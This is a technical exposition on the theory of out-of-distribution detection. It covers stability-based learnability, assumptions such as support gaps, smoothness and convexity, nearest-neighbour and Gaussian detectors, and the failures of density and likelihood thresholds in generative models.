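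The 2010 paper uses a general setting introduced by Vladimir Vapnik. A learner receives examples z from an unknown distribution D and must choose h from H to minimise the risk F(h), the expected value of a loss f(h; z). In classification, z is an input with its label, but the setting also covers regression, clustering and density estimation. Learnability is defined as for OOD detection, except that the definition covers every distribution D instead of only those in a domain space.

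In one of the paper's examples, the learner must find the centre of a distribution in a space with infinitely many dimensions, but each training example reveals only some of the coordinates. The candidates are the points at most one unit from the origin. An example consists of a point x and a list v, with v_i = 1 if coordinate i is visible and v_i = 0 if it is hidden. The loss is the distance from h to x along the visible coordinates:

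f(h; (x, v)) = √( Σ_i v_i (h_i − x_i)² ).

Suppose that x is always the origin and that each coordinate is visible with probability ½, independently of the others. The best answer is the origin, with a risk of 0. After n examples, any particular coordinate has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of having been hidden every time. Because there are infinitely many coordinates, almost surely at least one of them, j, has never been visible. The point one unit from the origin along coordinate j has an average loss of 0 on the sample, because that coordinate was always hidden, but its true risk is ½.

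This happens at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails, and ERM may return the bad point. The origin also has zero average loss, so ERM could return that instead. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss that leaves only one minimiser. Its risk is at least ½ at every sample size, although the best possible risk is at most 0.01.

The problem is still learnable. The learner can add a penalty, (λ/2)‖h‖², to the average loss it minimises, where ‖h‖ is the distance of h from the origin. In the original version of the example, the origin then has a penalised loss of 0 and the bad point has λ/2. The penalty works for other distributions too, because it makes the algorithm stable, meaning that changing one training example has little effect on the result.

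To see why, replace one of the n examples and let d be the distance that the minimiser moves. The penalty makes the objective rise by at least (λ/2)d² at distance d from its minimum. A single example can account for a difference of at most 2Ld/n, where L limits how quickly the loss changes as h moves. So

(λ/2)d² ≤ 2Ld/n, which gives d ≤ 4L/(λn).

The loss on any example then changes by at most 4L²/(λn). If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the penalty distorts the answer less and the algorithm becomes more stable as n grows, and the excess risk also falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Uniform convergence still fails because the bad point's average loss and true risk differ by ½ at every sample size.

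### Stability and what it guarantees

For the general definition, let S be a sample of n examples and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same sample with example i replaced by another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an algorithm A uniformly replace-one stable if, for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test example z′,

(1/n) Σ_i | f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) − f(A(S); z′) | ≤ ε_stable(n),

where ε_stable(n) falls to zero as n grows.

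Their main theorem is that a problem in the general setting is learnable if and only if some algorithm is both stable in this sense and asymptotically an ERM, meaning that its expected training loss approaches the lowest in the class. The algorithm's excess risk is at most its stability rate plus the amount by which its expected training loss exceeds that minimum. Stability replaces uniform convergence in the theorem, but the algorithm still has to fit the training data almost as well as possible. In ordinary classification, this replacement doesn't change which problems are learnable, because uniform convergence is already necessary there.

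In OOD detection, a stable ERM can still fail. With one known class, the rule that accepts everything returns the same detector for every sample, so it is perfectly stable. Its training error is zero, so it is also an ERM. It therefore meets both conditions of the theorem, and it is indeed optimal for ID risk, but its OOD risk is 1.

The theorem doesn't transfer because, in the 2010 setting, the training examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. The proof relies on this when it connects stability to generalisation. If z_i is a training example and z′_i is a fresh example from D, swapping the two changes no expected value. The average loss on training examples is therefore the average loss on fresh examples after adding them to the sample. It follows that

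E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ f(A(S); z′_i) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′_i) ],

where F_S is the average loss on the sample and S⁽ⁱ⁾ contains z′_i in place of z_i. The right-hand side measures stability on average, and the left-hand side is the expected gap between true risk and training error. For a detector trained on ID data, D is P, so the equation concerns the ID risk. An OOD input cannot change places with a training example because it comes from a different distribution.

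In the example with two intervals, the right-hand side is 0 for accepting everything, 0.02 for the smallest interval, 1 for accepting only the training points, and 0 for flagging everything. These figures are the same whether the OOD inputs come from Q or Q′, but the OOD risk of the smallest interval is 0 for Q and almost exactly 1 for Q′.

The definition of uniform stability covers every test example z′, including one from Q with the label "none of these". Replacing one training example therefore has little effect on a stable algorithm's OOD risk, on average over the examples one might replace. But that risk can still be high, because a stable algorithm can make the same errors on Q whatever training sample it receives.

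Another result in the 2010 paper shows that the stability requirement adds little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make any algorithm stable by running it on only √n of its n examples. With 10,000 examples, the new algorithm uses 100 and ignores the other 9,900. Replacing an ignored example changes nothing, and replacing a used one changes the 0–1 loss by at most 1, so the average change is at most 100/10,000, or 0.01.

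The same construction works for OOD detection. If an algorithm learns OOD detection in a domain space with excess risk ε(n), the version that uses only √n of its n examples has excess risk ε(√n), which also falls to zero. This version needs more data, but it is stable and learns in the same space. Every learnable detection problem therefore has a stable learner, and requiring stability cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable.

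The earlier problem with inputs a and b leads to the same conclusion. Its two cases produce identical training data, so no learner, stable or not, can keep its excess risk below 0.25 in both. A proof that some stable detector works therefore needs a further assumption to control the OOD risk, such as a restriction on where Q can put its probability.

### Stability in robust statistics

The word "stability" has a different meaning in robust statistics, the study of estimation from data that contain outliers. Fang and colleagues name this field as a direction for future work and cite several papers by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors. A single outlier can distort the mean. For example, if 99 measurements are close to 0 and one is 1,000, the mean is about 10, while the median stays close to 0. Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors look for estimators that resist outliers without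 losing accuracy in high dimensions.

In that research, stability is a property of a set of data points. Roughly, a set is stable if discarding any small fraction of its points barely changes its mean and covariance. When the genuine data are stable, an algorithm can estimate their mean accurately even if someone has mixed in a small fraction of arbitrary points. Algorithmic stability, by contrast, means that a learning rule's output changes little when one training example changes. A rule that accepts every input is stable in this sense on any data.

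Robust estimation could help when an ID training set is contaminated. Some detectors measure how far an input lies from the mean of a known class, relative to the spread of that class. A few stray photographs in the training set can inflate the estimated spread, so the detector accepts inputs that are too far away. A robust estimate of the spread would reduce this error.

Robust statistics would not overcome the impossibility theorems, which already assume a clean ID sample of any size. Even a perfect estimate of P leaves Q and α unknown. Robust statistics is also designed to limit the influence of outliers in the training data, whereas an OOD detector has to identify individual outliers at test time. If the training outliers came from Q, they would contain some information about it, but the learner would then have OOD data, which the theorems assume it does not.

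## Distance, smoothness and convexity as assumptions

When P and Q have disjoint supports, a perfect detector exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from ID data without further assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it helps to assume that the supports are a known distance apart, that the densities change gradually, or that the ID support is convex. In each case a simple algorithm can learn to detect, although the convex case needs one extra condition. However, the algorithm often succeeds only in a weaker sense than the definition used so far requires.

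### Learning without a fixed sample size

Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform, meaning that one sample size must be enough for every domain in the space. Garov and Chaudhuri add a non-uniform version, in which the number of examples may depend on the domain. The algorithm receives a target excess risk ε and a permitted failure probability δ, with no fixed limit on how many ID examples it draws. It must stop with probability 1, and the detector it returns must have an excess risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

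The learner doesn't know the domain, so it has to decide from the data when it has seen enough. Suppose P is uniform over an unknown number of well-separated clusters, and the learner accepts only the clusters it has already seen. After 100 examples, it may have found every cluster if there are ten, but only about 100 of them if there are a million. It can tell these cases apart by drawing another 100 examples, since almost all of them will fall in familiar clusters in the first case and almost none in the second.

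This check measures only the ID risk, so the learner needs some other reason to believe that its OOD risk is low.

### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Garov and Chaudhuri get that reason from a general procedure. Given a sample S, the procedure finds every domain (P, Q) in the space that could have produced S, meaning that the support of P contains S. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the support of Q in all of these domains, and flags everything else.

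For example, suppose the ID support is always an interval and Q always lies outside it. If the training points are 2, 5 and 9, every possible ID support contains [2, 9], so the procedure accepts that interval. It flags 9.5, because P's support might end at 9.2 and Q might produce 9.5.

The true domain is always among the candidates, so the accepted region contains no true OOD input and the OOD risk is zero, whatever the sample size. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats accept-or-flag detection as a case of learning from positive examples only. Researchers in that field have studied the same ban on false acceptances as "one-sided error".

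All the remaining risk is ID risk, which can be large. If the space contains every domain with disjoint supports, any input outside the sample could be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the training points. When P has a density, the ID risk then stays at 1 however large the sample. An assumption helps if it implies that no OOD inputs lie in some region around each training example.

If the ID risk does fall towards zero, the learner can stop by testing itself. One way is to build a detector, try it on m fresh ID examples, and stop if it flags at most a fraction ε/2 of them. Otherwise the learner collects more data and tries again. A detector with an ID risk above ε passes this test with probability at most exp(−εm/8). If round k uses

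m = (8/ε) ln(2ᵏ/δ)

fresh examples, the probability of stopping too early in any round is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + …, which adds up to δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first test needs about 2,950 examples, and each later test needs about 550 more than the one before.

This test does not check the assumption about Q. If OOD inputs come closer to the training data than the learner assumed, the ID examples look the same, so the learner stops with a false guarantee.

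### Supports a known distance apart

The far-OOD assumption is that the supports of P and Q are more than τ apart, for some τ that the learner knows. Points within τ of a training example are then safe to accept, so the algorithm accepts the union of the balls of radius τ around the examples. The general procedure gives the same region when applied to the space of all domains that satisfy this assumption.

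To see how much data this takes, divide the ID support into M cells that are each at most τ across. As soon as one training example lands in a cell, the algorithm accepts the whole cell. A cell with probability p is still empty after N examples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected ID risk. This is at most p·exp(−Np), which peaks at p = 1/N with the value 1/(eN). Adding up the cells gives

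expected ID risk ≤ M/(eN).

If P is supported on the unit square and τ is about 0.14, cells of side 0.1 are small enough, so M is 100. About 3,700 examples then bring the expected ID risk down to 1%. In ten dimensions, a cube with the same diameter has a side of about 0.045, so M rises to about 3 × 10¹³, and the bound guarantees the same risk with about 10¹⁵ examples.

The bound has to cover the worst possible P, so it is often pessimistic. For a uniform P on the unit square, roughly 100 examples are enough. But a ball of radius 0.14 in ten dimensions has a volume of only 8 × 10⁻⁹, so even a uniform P on the ten-dimensional cube needs at least 560 million. A gap between the supports makes detection learnable, but learning can still take a very large number of examples. That number depends on how many cells it takes to cover the ID support, so it can be far lower if the data lie close to a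 low-dimensional surface.

A uniform guarantee needs an upper limit on M. Garov and Chaudhuri get one by assuming that the ID support has a diameter of at most R, with R known. In n dimensions, fewer than (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ cells then cover it, wherever it lies. They show that the ID risk exceeds ε with probability at most M·exp(−εN/M), which is below δ once

N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

For M = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 76,000 examples.

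Without a limit on the diameter, no fixed sample size works. P could occupy any number of sites spaced 2τ apart, with Q on the sites in between, and a learner with examples from only a few of P's sites can't determine which other sites belong to P. Non-uniform learning is still possible, because the learner can estimate the size of the support first. It draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, about 740 for the same ε and δ, and measures the distance from a fixed first example to the farthest one. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the ball of that radius around the first example contains all but ε/2 of P. The learner can then calculate how many more examples it needs to cover the ball.

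The learner must know a positive lower bound on τ, not just that some gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri show that disjoint supports are insufficient by using a family of domains in which every domain has a gap, but the gaps can be arbitrarily small. The user therefore has to supply the bound, since it can't be learned from any amount of ID data.

### Smooth densities

Smoothness can replace the gap, which allows Q to come arbitrarily close to P. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if

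|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for all x and y. When γ = 1, this simply limits the slope to C. The learner has to know both constants, and the supports must still be disjoint.

Suppose first that Q has such a density, q. Since q is zero on the ID support, it is at most C·r^γ within distance r of any training example. The learner can therefore keep the OOD risk low by accepting only small neighbourhoods of the training examples. In their proof, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into cells of diameter r and accept each cell that contains a training example. If the accepted cells have a total volume of at most V, the OOD risk is at most C·r^γ·V.

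This assumption requires more examples than a gap does. If P lies in the unit square, C and γ are both 1, and the target OOD risk is 1%, r has to be 0.01. Covering the square takes 20,000 cells of that diameter, and the expected ID risk reaches 1% after about 740,000 examples, compared with 3,700 with a gap. Without the smoothness assumption, Q could put all its probability right next to a training example, and no choice of r would guarantee a low OOD risk.

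When P has the smooth density instead, Q can put all its mass on a single point, so even a small neighbourhood can contain all of it. But P's density must be low near any possible OOD input, at most C·r^γ within a distance r, so a cell that contains many training examples cannot intersect the support of Q. The algorithm counts the training examples in each cell and accepts the cells that contain many.

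For example, let P be a triangular density that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, so that C = 1. The learner uses cells of width 0.01. A cell that touches the support of Q has an ID density of at most 0.01, and therefore a probability of at most 0.0001. Out of a million training examples, it should receive no more than about 100, so a threshold of 200 will almost certainly exclude it. The threshold also rejects cells at the two ends of the triangle, but these contain less than 0.3% of P.

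The general proof works the same way. Let V be the volume of the region that the cells cover. Cells with an average ID density below ε/V together contain at most ε of P's probability mass, so the learner can reject them all. It makes the cells small enough that 4C·r^γ is less than ε/V, and sets the threshold at a density of 2C·r^γ. With enough examples, every cell that touches the support of Q falls below the threshold, and every cell with an average ID density of at least ε/V lies above it.

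Both versions give uniform learnability if the ID support has a known maximum diameter. Otherwise the learner first finds a ball that contains most of P, as in the far-OOD case, and the learnability is non-uniform.

Requiring both a smooth density and disjoint supports rules out several common distributions. A uniform P fails because its density jumps at the edge of its support. Garov and Chaudhuri list Gaussian, beta and exponential distributions as standard examples of smooth densities. But a Gaussian P has positive density everywhere, so no Q can have a support disjoint from P's, and an exponential density jumps at zero. The theorems apply to densities that taper to exactly zero and remain zero beyond that point.

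### Convex ID supports

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it must contain the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set containing them. The algorithm accepts only points in this hull as ID, and since Q lies outside the ID support, the OOD risk is zero.

In one dimension the hull is the interval from the smallest training point to the largest. Its expected ID risk is at most 2/(N + 1) for every P, so 199 examples are enough to keep it to 1% or less. This guarantee is uniform and requires no limit on the length of the support.

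The guarantee fails in two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a P with almost all its probability spread evenly around a circle and the rest spread over the inside. The support is the whole disc, which is convex. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that meets the circle only at training points. Those points have zero probability, so the hull misses nearly all of P however large the sample is.

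A different algorithm would not solve the problem. The line through two neighbouring training points on the circle cuts a thin sliver off the disc. The rest of the disc is still convex and contains the sample, so Q might lie in the sliver. The learner cannot tell whether an input on the arc between the two points is ID or OOD, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even non-uniform learning is impossible.

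Requiring P to have a density, which need not be smooth, fixes this. The boundary of a convex set has zero area (or volume), so P puts no probability on it. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest share of P on either side of any line, or plane in higher dimensions, through that point. The point lies in the hull if there are training examples on both sides of every such line or plane. Half-spaces in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, so a large enough sample includes a point in every half-space with probability above any chosen λ. The hull then contains every point deeper than λ. All points in the interior of the support have positive depth, so as λ shrinks, the hull comes to contain almost all of P's probability.

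How quickly this happens depends on P, even when the diameter is bounded. Spreading the probability that was on the circumference over a ring 0.000005 wide, just inside a circle of radius 1, gives P a density. But even if 100 training points are evenly spaced around the ring, the sides of their hull dip about 0.0005 inside the circle, so the hull misses nearly all of P. A thin enough ring has the same effect for any fixed sample size, so learning is non-uniform, though a learner that tests itself on fresh examples will detect that it needs to continue.

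The table shows Garov and Chaudhuri's results. "No" means that no algorithm can learn the space of all domains that satisfy the assumption. The supports of P and Q are disjoint in every case.

| Further assumption | Region the algorithm accepts | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Balls of radius τ around the examples | Yes | If the ID support has bounded diameter |
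| Q has a Hölder-smooth density | Small cells that contain an example | Yes | If the ID support has bounded diameter |
| P has a Hölder-smooth density | Small cells that contain many examples | Yes | If the ID support has bounded diameter |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | Convex hull of the examples | No | No |
| The same, and P has a density | Convex hull of the examples | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

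If there is a gap or the density is smooth, the learner knows in advance how small its cells must be, and a bounded support contains a limited number of them. Convexity doesn't determine a cell size, and after seeing one example in the thin ring, the learner can safely accept almost no other points.

These results concern only the decision to accept or flag. With several known classes, Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the detector and the ordinary classifier behind it each meet their own guarantee, the combination does too.

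Disjoint supports matter here too. Suppose that two equally likely classes and Q are all uniform on [0, 1], and the OOD share is 0.4. Every input is more likely to be ID than OOD, so the best detector accepts them all. The classifier then has to guess the class, which gives a total risk of 0.7, while flagging every input as OOD gives a risk of 0.6.

### Nearest-neighbour detectors

The ball rule accepts an input if its nearest training example is within τ. Detectors in practical use work similarly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) run each input through a trained network and take the features from its second-to-last layer, a vector of 512 numbers in their smaller network and 2,048 in the larger one. They scale each vector to length 1 and measure its distance to the k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The detector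 flags the input if this distance is above the usual 95% threshold.

At k = 1 the detector is the ball rule. With a larger k, an input needs more neighbours nearby to count as in-distribution, so the distance also measures how dense P is around it, as in the rule for a smooth P.

In 2022, Fang and colleagues remarked that this kind of detector is consistent for far-OOD data if the input space is compact (closed and bounded, when the inputs are lists of numbers) and the known classes are themselves learnable. They gave no proof alongside the remark, but the cell argument supplies one for the decision to accept or flag. If the threshold is τ, the detector never accepts an OOD input. It accepts every ID input whose cell contains at least k training examples, and a calculation like the one above gives

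expected ID risk ≤ kM/(N + 1).

Compactness makes M finite, so the bound falls to zero. But with the usual 95% threshold, the ID risk can't fall to zero, as in the squares experiment.

The bound also shows how far the theory is from practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With k = 50, the bound reaches 1% only if M is at most 10, so each of the ten classes would have to fit into a single cell smaller than the gap between ID and OOD features. The theorem also requires examples drawn independently of the distance measure, but here the network that defines the distances was trained on the same images. Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their results still generally fall short of explaining why detectors work on so many benchmarks.

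Sun and colleagues justify their rule separately by proving that it agrees with a Bayes classifier, which accepts an input when its estimated probability of being ID is high enough. They describe the method as free of distributional assumptions, which is true for P, but the proof assumes that Q spreads evenly over the region where P has low density. Under this assumption, the decision depends only on the density of P, which the method estimates from the distance to the k-th neighbour. The theorem doesn't bound the error of that estimate, and it doesn't apply to a Q that concentrates somewhere else.

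### Gaussian classes

A stronger assumption about P reduces the data needed. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that each known class has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_j and a shared covariance matrix Σ. In ten dimensions, a single class then has 65 unknown numbers (ten for the mean and 55 for the covariance), compared with the roughly 3 × 10¹³ cells that the ball rule needed.

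Their score, GEM, uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a class mean relative to the spread of the class:

GEM(x) = log Σ_j exp(−½ (x − μ_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_j)),

where the sum runs over the classes. If the classes are equally common, this equals the logarithm of the ID density plus a constant. A threshold on GEM is therefore a threshold on the density of P, which Morteza and Li take as the ideal detector.

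They contrast this with scores from an ordinary classifier. Take two classes on a line, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. A classifier with logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 gives exactly the right class probabilities. Its scores at four inputs are:

| Input x | Largest softmax probability | Negative energy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 8.00 | −4.50 |
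| 10 | 1.000 | 18.00 | −32.00 |

An input of 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class, but its softmax score is at the maximum, and the energy score ranks it as more in-distribution than any training input. Only the GEM score falls as the input moves away from both classes. The class probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so even a perfect classifier may contain no information about the density of P.

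A threshold on the density is ideal only when nothing is known about Q. Let P be a standard Gaussian with one class, and let Q be the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by three standard deviations. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts about 15% of OOD inputs in one dimension and about 84% in 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, random variation in the other 99 directions makes the shift hard to detect. A detector designed for Q would use only the direction of the shift, and it would accept about 9% of OOD inputs in any number of dimensions.

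Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, so the overlap theorem also applies here, and no detector reaches zero risk. Agreement with the density of P is a weaker guarantee than the ones in the table.

Researchers disagree about whether the features of real networks are Gaussian. Morteza and Li cite earlier experiments in support, but Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the assumption. With thousands of images, such a test can detect even a small departure from a Gaussian, so the Gaussian model may still be a useful approximation.

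### Distances in learned features

The far-OOD assumption depends on how one measures distance. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs has little to do with what they show, and a network's features can separate inputs that are not separated in pixel space. The scaling of the features also matters. Sun and colleagues' detector for ImageNet photographs accepted 38% of OOD inputs at the 95% threshold when every feature vector was scaled to the same length, and nearly all of them without that scaling.

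Training can also remove a gap. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses inputs of the form x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. A linear network computes features z = Ax, and a penalty on A discourages keeping information that isn't needed to predict the label. Since s doesn't help with that prediction, the best A can discard everything outside the direction a.

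Suppose a = (1, 0), the ID inputs lie close to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the OOD inputs are (1, 10) and (−1, 10). The two groups are about 10 apart in input space, so the ball rule could easily separate them there. In the learned features, both groups lie at the same two points. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proves a general version of this for nearest-neighbour scores. If ID and OOD features nearly match in the directions that separate the classes, and vary little in the others, the scores of the two groups have nearly the same distribution. No threshold can then separate them well, and more ID data won't help.

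The far-OOD theorem applies to learned features only if the network keeps P and Q apart by a known distance. It does so whenever the features of any two inputs are at least c times as far apart as the inputs, for some known c > 0. A gap of τ between the inputs then leaves a gap of at least cτ between the features. A classifier that learns to ignore everything irrelevant to its labels violates this condition, because it maps very different inputs to the same features.

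## Generative models and density estimation

A generative model learns the distribution of whole inputs, whereas a classifier can discard the features that would reveal an OOD input. Many generative models can compute a density p(x) for any input x, so a simple way to detect OOD inputs is to train such a model on ID data and flag inputs with a low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and it seems to require no OOD data.

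### What a density threshold assumes

Suppose there is one known class, and let p and q be the densities of P and Q. Accepting an input x contributes αq(x) to the α-risk, and flagging it contributes (1 − α)p(x). The best detector therefore accepts x when

p(x)/q(x) > α/(1 − α).

If Q is uniform over a region of volume V, then q(x) = 1/V and the rule becomes

p(x) > α/((1 − α)V),

which is a threshold on the density of P alone. Flagging low-density inputs is therefore optimal if OOD inputs spread evenly over the input space. It is also optimal for any other Q for which p/q increases with p.

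In general, the learner replaces Q with a known reference distribution µ. If the probabilities Q and µ assign to any set differ by at most η, this changes a detector's OOD risk by at most η. The best detector for µ then has an α-risk under Q at most 2αη above that of the best detector for Q. If Q is very different from µ, there is no such guarantee.

### Density levels as a classification problem

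Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turned the choice of µ into a learning method. Let r(x) be the density of P relative to µ, which is p(x) divided by the density of µ. The goal is to find the inputs where r exceeds some level ρ. Steinwart and colleagues label ID inputs "normal" and draws from µ "anomalous", and weight the two kinds of error as follows:

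R(h) = 1/(1 + ρ) · P(h flags x) + ρ/(1 + ρ) · µ(h accepts x).

This is the α-risk with µ in place of Q and α = ρ/(1 + ρ). With these weights, an input x is normal with probability r(x)/(r(x) + ρ), which is above ½ exactly when r(x) > ρ. The best classifier therefore accepts exactly the inputs above the density level.

The learner can now estimate both parts of the risk, the first from the ID sample and the second by drawing from µ. ERM works again because its objective includes a cost for accepting too much. In the earlier example with two intervals, P is uniform over [0, 1] and [2, 3], and the learner has 99 training points. If µ is uniform on [0, 5] and ρ = 1, the risks are:

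| Rule | Share of P flagged | Share of µ accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accept the smallest interval containing all training points | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Accept [0, 1] and [2, 3] | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Accepting every input no longer achieves the lowest training error. The best rule accepts only the two ID intervals, so it rejects OOD inputs from [4, 5] and from the gap between the intervals. It would accept every OOD input if Q were uniform on [0, 1].

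As in ordinary classification, ERM comes close to the best rule in the class for every P if the class has finite VC dimension. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the learner knows α and the only possible out-distribution is µ.

Steinwart and colleagues point out that statisticians were already using a form of ERM for this problem without recognising it as ERM. The statisticians' "excess mass" method maximises P(h accepts x) − ρµ(h accepts x), which equals 1 − (1 + ρ)R(h), so maximising it minimises the risk R(h). Steinwart and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, on ID examples and artificial draws from µ. They proved that if the input space is compact and the settings are suitable, the classifier's risk approaches the lowest possible for every P that has a density relative to µ.

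They tested the method on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records with 12 features each. With µ uniform, their method and a mixture of Gaussians had nearly the same risk at most density levels, and both did much better than a single Gaussian or a standard one-class support vector machine. The test contained no labelled intrusions. Its "anomalies" were uniform random draws, so it measured only how well each method found the density level.

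Uniform draws are even less informative about images. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Under a uniform µ, the probability that neighbouring pixels never differ by more than 64 in any colour is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. A detector could accept every image this smooth, whatever it depicts, without measurably increasing its risk under µ. Steinwart and colleagues stress that µ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly, so the user should choose them to suit the application.

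### Density depends on coordinates

High-density inputs are not necessarily common. Let P be a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with log-density

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − |x|²/2.

The density is highest at the origin. For a typical sample, |x|² is about 1,000, so the log-density at the origin is about 500 nats higher (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm). But samples almost never fall near the origin, because there is very little volume there. Their distance from it is usually between 30 and 33, and the probability of a distance below 25 is less than 10⁻²⁰.

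A density threshold would accept every input from a Q concentrated at the origin. This is consistent with the threshold's assumption that Q is uniform, because a uniform Q would almost never produce such inputs.

The ranking also depends on how we describe the inputs. The density of the distance r from the origin is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the origin and peaks near 31.6. A threshold on this density would flag the origin, even though P is the same.

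Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, made this the basis of a general objection. If an invertible function f gives each input x a new description z = f(x), the density of z is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J measures how much f stretches volume around x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises its density. For example, suppose x has density 2x on [0, 1]:

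| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three coordinates contain the same information, but the input x = 0.1 looks unusual in the first row, looks ordinary in the second, and has by far the higher density in the third.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. If P has positive density everywhere on a convex region, then for any continuous score bounded below by a positive number, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score, and it needs to alter only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which inputs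 are unusual.

One of their examples uses an image of random pixels. Most pixels are nearly black, and a few white ones stand out. The black pixels spread over a much larger volume of colour values, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. One dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold would flag the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see, and accept the white ones.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a good detector, given unlimited data, should make the same decisions under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. According to appliedAI's TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because of this principle. The paper later appeared in a journal. The reviewers' objection was reasonable, because a user may have good reasons to prefer one description of the data to another. But the paper's calculations hold even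 if one rejects the principle, and they show that this preference is a substantive assumption.

Density ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels in p/q. The density of P relative to µ is also unchanged, as long as µ is transformed together with P. A plain density threshold does depend on coordinates, because a distribution that is uniform over pixel values may no longer be uniform after the pixels are transformed.

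### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) used Glow, a normalising flow, for the main test in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* A flow is an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise, so the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of any image under the model. They report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

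| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The difference for the photographs is 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model gave house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of new photographs of the kind it was trained on. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag the photographs before the house numbers.

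Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in variational autoencoders, which generate images from a compressed code. Stopping the training early didn't help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick et al. first suspected the volume term, the part of the density that comes from the Jacobian, because it accounted for the higher density of house numbers. But house numbers still had higher density when they trained flows whose volume term was the same for every image. For these flows, they could explain the difference by the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

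The Gaussian example shows how low variance can have this effect. Let Q have the same mean as P but half the standard deviation. In 1,000 dimensions, |x|² then averages 250 instead of 1,000, so the log-density under P is on average about 375 nats higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. A learner with the exact density of P would make the same mistake.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a cause in the flow networks themselves, which learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. This helps explain why smooth, unfamiliar images can get a high density, since neighbouring pixels are easy to predict from one another in most images.

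### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

Four of the five researchers behind the 2018 experiments proposed a different test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). A distribution's typical set consists of the inputs whose log-density is close to the average. The test computes

| −log p(x) − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images, and flags x if the result is large. It therefore flags densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The origin is 500 nats above the average, so the test easily flags it.

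The typicality test succeeded on many of the dataset pairs where a density threshold had failed, but its performance on the same pair varied sharply between generative models. It also cannot detect OOD images whose log-densities match those of the training images.

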